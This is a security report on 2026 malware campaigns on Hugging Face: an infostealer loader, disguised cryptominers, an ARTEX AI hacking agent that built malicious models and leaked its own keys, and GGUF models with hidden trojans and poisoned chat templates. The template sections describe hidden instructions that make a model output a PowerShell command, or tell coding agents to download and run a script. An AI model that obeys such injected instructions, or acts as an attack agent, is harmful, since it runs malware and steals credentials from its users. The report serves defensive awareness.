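The script first printed fake training output to look like a real loader, then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files for damage. This function fetched a snippet from a public text-sharing site, extracted a command from it, and ran that command in a hidden PowerShell window. On Linux and Mac, this step failed without an error message. On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights and made Microsoft Defender, the built-in antivirus program, ignore the file it was about to run. The second script started that file through a scheduled task named after the Microsoft Edge updater and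 deleted the task seconds later.

The file was an infostealer. It took screenshots and collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, and saved logins for remote servers, then sent everything to the attacker. It also checked for signs that it was running on a researcher's test machine.

HiddenLayer did not report what the Hub's scanners had shown for this repository. A scanner could have detected that the script passed downloaded text to PowerShell, but the harmful command was never on the Hub, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the repository.

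Open-OSS/privacy-filter showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and reached first place on the trending list. HiddenLayer judged the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". It had strong evidence for the likes, since 504 of the 667 accounts had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. HiddenLayer gave no such evidence for the downloads, but whoever faked the likes had the same reason to fake the downloads. The fake popularity may still have attracted real users, since a place on the trending list makes a repository easier to find. It is unknown how many of them ran the script. HiddenLayer named no victims, and advised anyone who had run it on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored there.

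Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. Most were named after well-known models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and all contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same place. The campaign had therefore been running for almost two weeks when HiddenLayer found it. One of the campaign's servers had also hosted a program linked to an earlier attack on npm users, so HiddenLayer thought the same people might be targeting several open-source sites. Hugging Face confirmed that Open-OSS/privacy-filter broke its rules and removed it.

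### September and October: miners posing as small Qwen2 models

In June another security company, Pluto Security, disclosed a flaw in the transformers library itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026), an attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file, and loading the model would run it even with `trust_remote_code` turned off. The attacker in Pluto's next discovery relied on users to turn that setting on, so did not need such a flaw.

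Pluto found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*. The campaign began in September and came in two waves. The uploads were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on their own GPU servers with Xinference and GPUStack.

The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the user allowed its code to run, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's hardware to earn coins for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run such software, and take over the host machine.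 Deleting the miner might therefore not remove the attacker's access to the server.

Hugging Face's automatic checks did not detect the threat. According to Antipov, the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code did. This is a particularly poor result for JFrog, which had presented its scanner as a tool that works out what a model's code does.

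By 28 October, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto warned that download counts are not the number of infected servers.

Pluto found signs that the miners had run on real machines. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. This is better evidence of harm than researchers had for any of the earlier models, although payments to a wallet do not show how each machine became infected.

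The researchers discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After the researchers complained, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts. Within days, another 19 repositories appeared. When Antipov wrote about the campaign on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, but a copy from an account named htt0118 was still available. Comments in the code, the use of Alibaba's cloud servers and the hours of activity led Pluto to think the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, but it did not identify anyone.

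An attacker can easily move between hubs because the same kind of upload works on several of them. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) treat untrusted code that runs during loading as a problem for Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG, and attribute it to the flexibility these hubs give uploaders.

### 24 November: an AI agent that leaked its own keys

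ARTEX is an AI hacking agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out an attack. In early November, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described findings by the security company Check Point that criminals were using it. On 24 November, JFrog reported that an ARTEX agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built fake models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

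ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the agent's first upload, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose name suggested an adjusted version of Meta's small Llama model. The payload could run in three ways. The configuration file directed transformers to the attacker's Python files, which ran if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same payload. The third route was the chat template, a small script that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads.

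Chat templates are written in Jinja2, which can run any Python code unless the program using it restricts templates. Transformers has such restrictions, and JFrog had previously found that Ollama and current versions of llama-cpp-python, another program for running GGUF models, do not run code hidden in templates. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default. The first model was therefore dangerous mainly to people who had allowed its Python files to run, or who used older or less restrictive software.

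The payload collected passwords and keys from the server's environment settings, where many programs keep them. It also looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access key stored in the payload. A company that watches for connections to unknown servers might not notice this, because its model servers already connect to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from the Hub but not upload to it.

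Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the agent tested the payload on its own machine, and the payload posted the agent's API key, database password and task list to Hugging Face. JFrog learned from this data that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. That makes it less likely that this was a harmless experiment, but JFrog did not find out who was directing the agent. The agent also made little effort to hide its purpose, since the file list included a file called `modeling_evil.py`.

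Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. The repository had no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The repository's payload searched for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to one model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, only two of which were fake models. Nine were malformed repositories the agent had used to test how software loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model. The names of the other two, "loot" and "lootrepo", suggest they were for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the payload had sent back data from a real victim.

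AI agents had also broken into Hugging Face's own systems in July. The attack began with a malicious dataset rather than a model, according to the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### 27 November: the Mir2k and timdedid models

Three days after JFrog's report, a researcher at the Malspark project described five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that one account, Mir2k, had hidden a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, at the end of two of the files.

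GGUF permits this because programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file listed at its start, where a header and tables give the position and size of each tensor, or block of weights. If the last tensor ends at five gigabytes but the file continues for another 11 megabytes, the model still loads and answers normally, and the user sees no warning. The safetensors loader, by contrast, checks that the listed tensors fill the file exactly and rejects it if anything is left over.

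In one of its models, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, it compressed the trojan, removing the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program.

A trojan stored at the end of the model file cannot start by itself, because programs that run models don't read that part. Mir2k used the chat template to get the user to start it. The account uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates added a hidden instruction, in French, for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If the user ran that line in PowerShell, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the trojan and started it. Mir2k changed the templates again about nine hours after the first replacement. ThreatRoundup's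 *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that the command originally looked for the file in one fixed place, but after this change it searched all of the user's folders.

The trojan could steal browser passwords, target two cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and use the webcam. It mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It also marked itself as essential to Windows, so stopping it would crash the computer.

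The other account, timdedid, had uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised as "uncensored" and suited to cybersecurity work. These contained no trojan. When the user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for coding agents (programs that let a model run commands on the computer) to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. As Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, this works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

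Both templates did their normal job of adding text to the conversation, so neither had to break out of the restrictions that stopped the ARTEX agent's template trick. The added text never appeared in the chat window. Pillar Security, an AI security company, had described this kind of attack in July 2025 and warned that an attacker could make a repository's page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a poisoned one. It later tested the method on 18 models and four programs for running them. It argues that anyone who reads a poisoned template can spot the added instructions, but that people do not yet treat templates as code that needs checking. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of GGUF templates, also noted that most practitioners can see little of what their models are told.

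A safetensors model can also have a poisoned template, usually in a separate file, so switching to safetensors would not have stopped timdedid's attack. It would have prevented Mir2k from hiding a trojan after the weights.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five models while they were online. File size may be part of the reason. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, and one of Mir2k's models had nine billion parameters, which usually means a file larger than that.

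The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 of them from the two Mir2k models. Malspark reported this in its headline as "2400+ Victims", although Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Nobody has reported a confirmed infection, and even the number of people who downloaded the models would overstate infections. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November had the trojan but not the instruction to start it, and later copies did nothing unless the user ran the command. The strange line of code at the top of every answer must have put some users off.

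*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the download count had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers who had read Malspark's report. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy, and Cornelißen confirmed on 29 November that they were offline.

A copy of timdedid's model was still available that day on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen compared its digital fingerprint with the one Malspark had published and found that the file was identical.

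### What Malspark's scan inspected

Malspark announced that it had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models. The scan looked only for a narrow category of malicious model, so the Hub may contain others.

Faisal reports that 226,310 of those repositories had GGUF files. ThreatRoundup adds that Malspark examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Even if every template came from a different repository, they would cover fewer than one repository in five. Malspark's scanning tool checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and for data after the last tensor. Neither check would find a malicious pickle, or a Python file like the one in MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny.

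The tool can find extra data without examining the weights, because the tables at the start of the file show where the weights should end. This makes it practical to check a 2.56-petabyte (2.56 million gigabyte) collection of GGUF files. But the tool would not reveal malware inside the weights. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid a program there by changing the least important digits of the weights.

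The total also depends on which templates count as malicious. *Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models on the Hub, found 24 malicious templates. Its definition includes templates that suppress content or change the model's answers depending on what the user types, so some of the 24 may not have been attempts to run code on anyone's computer.
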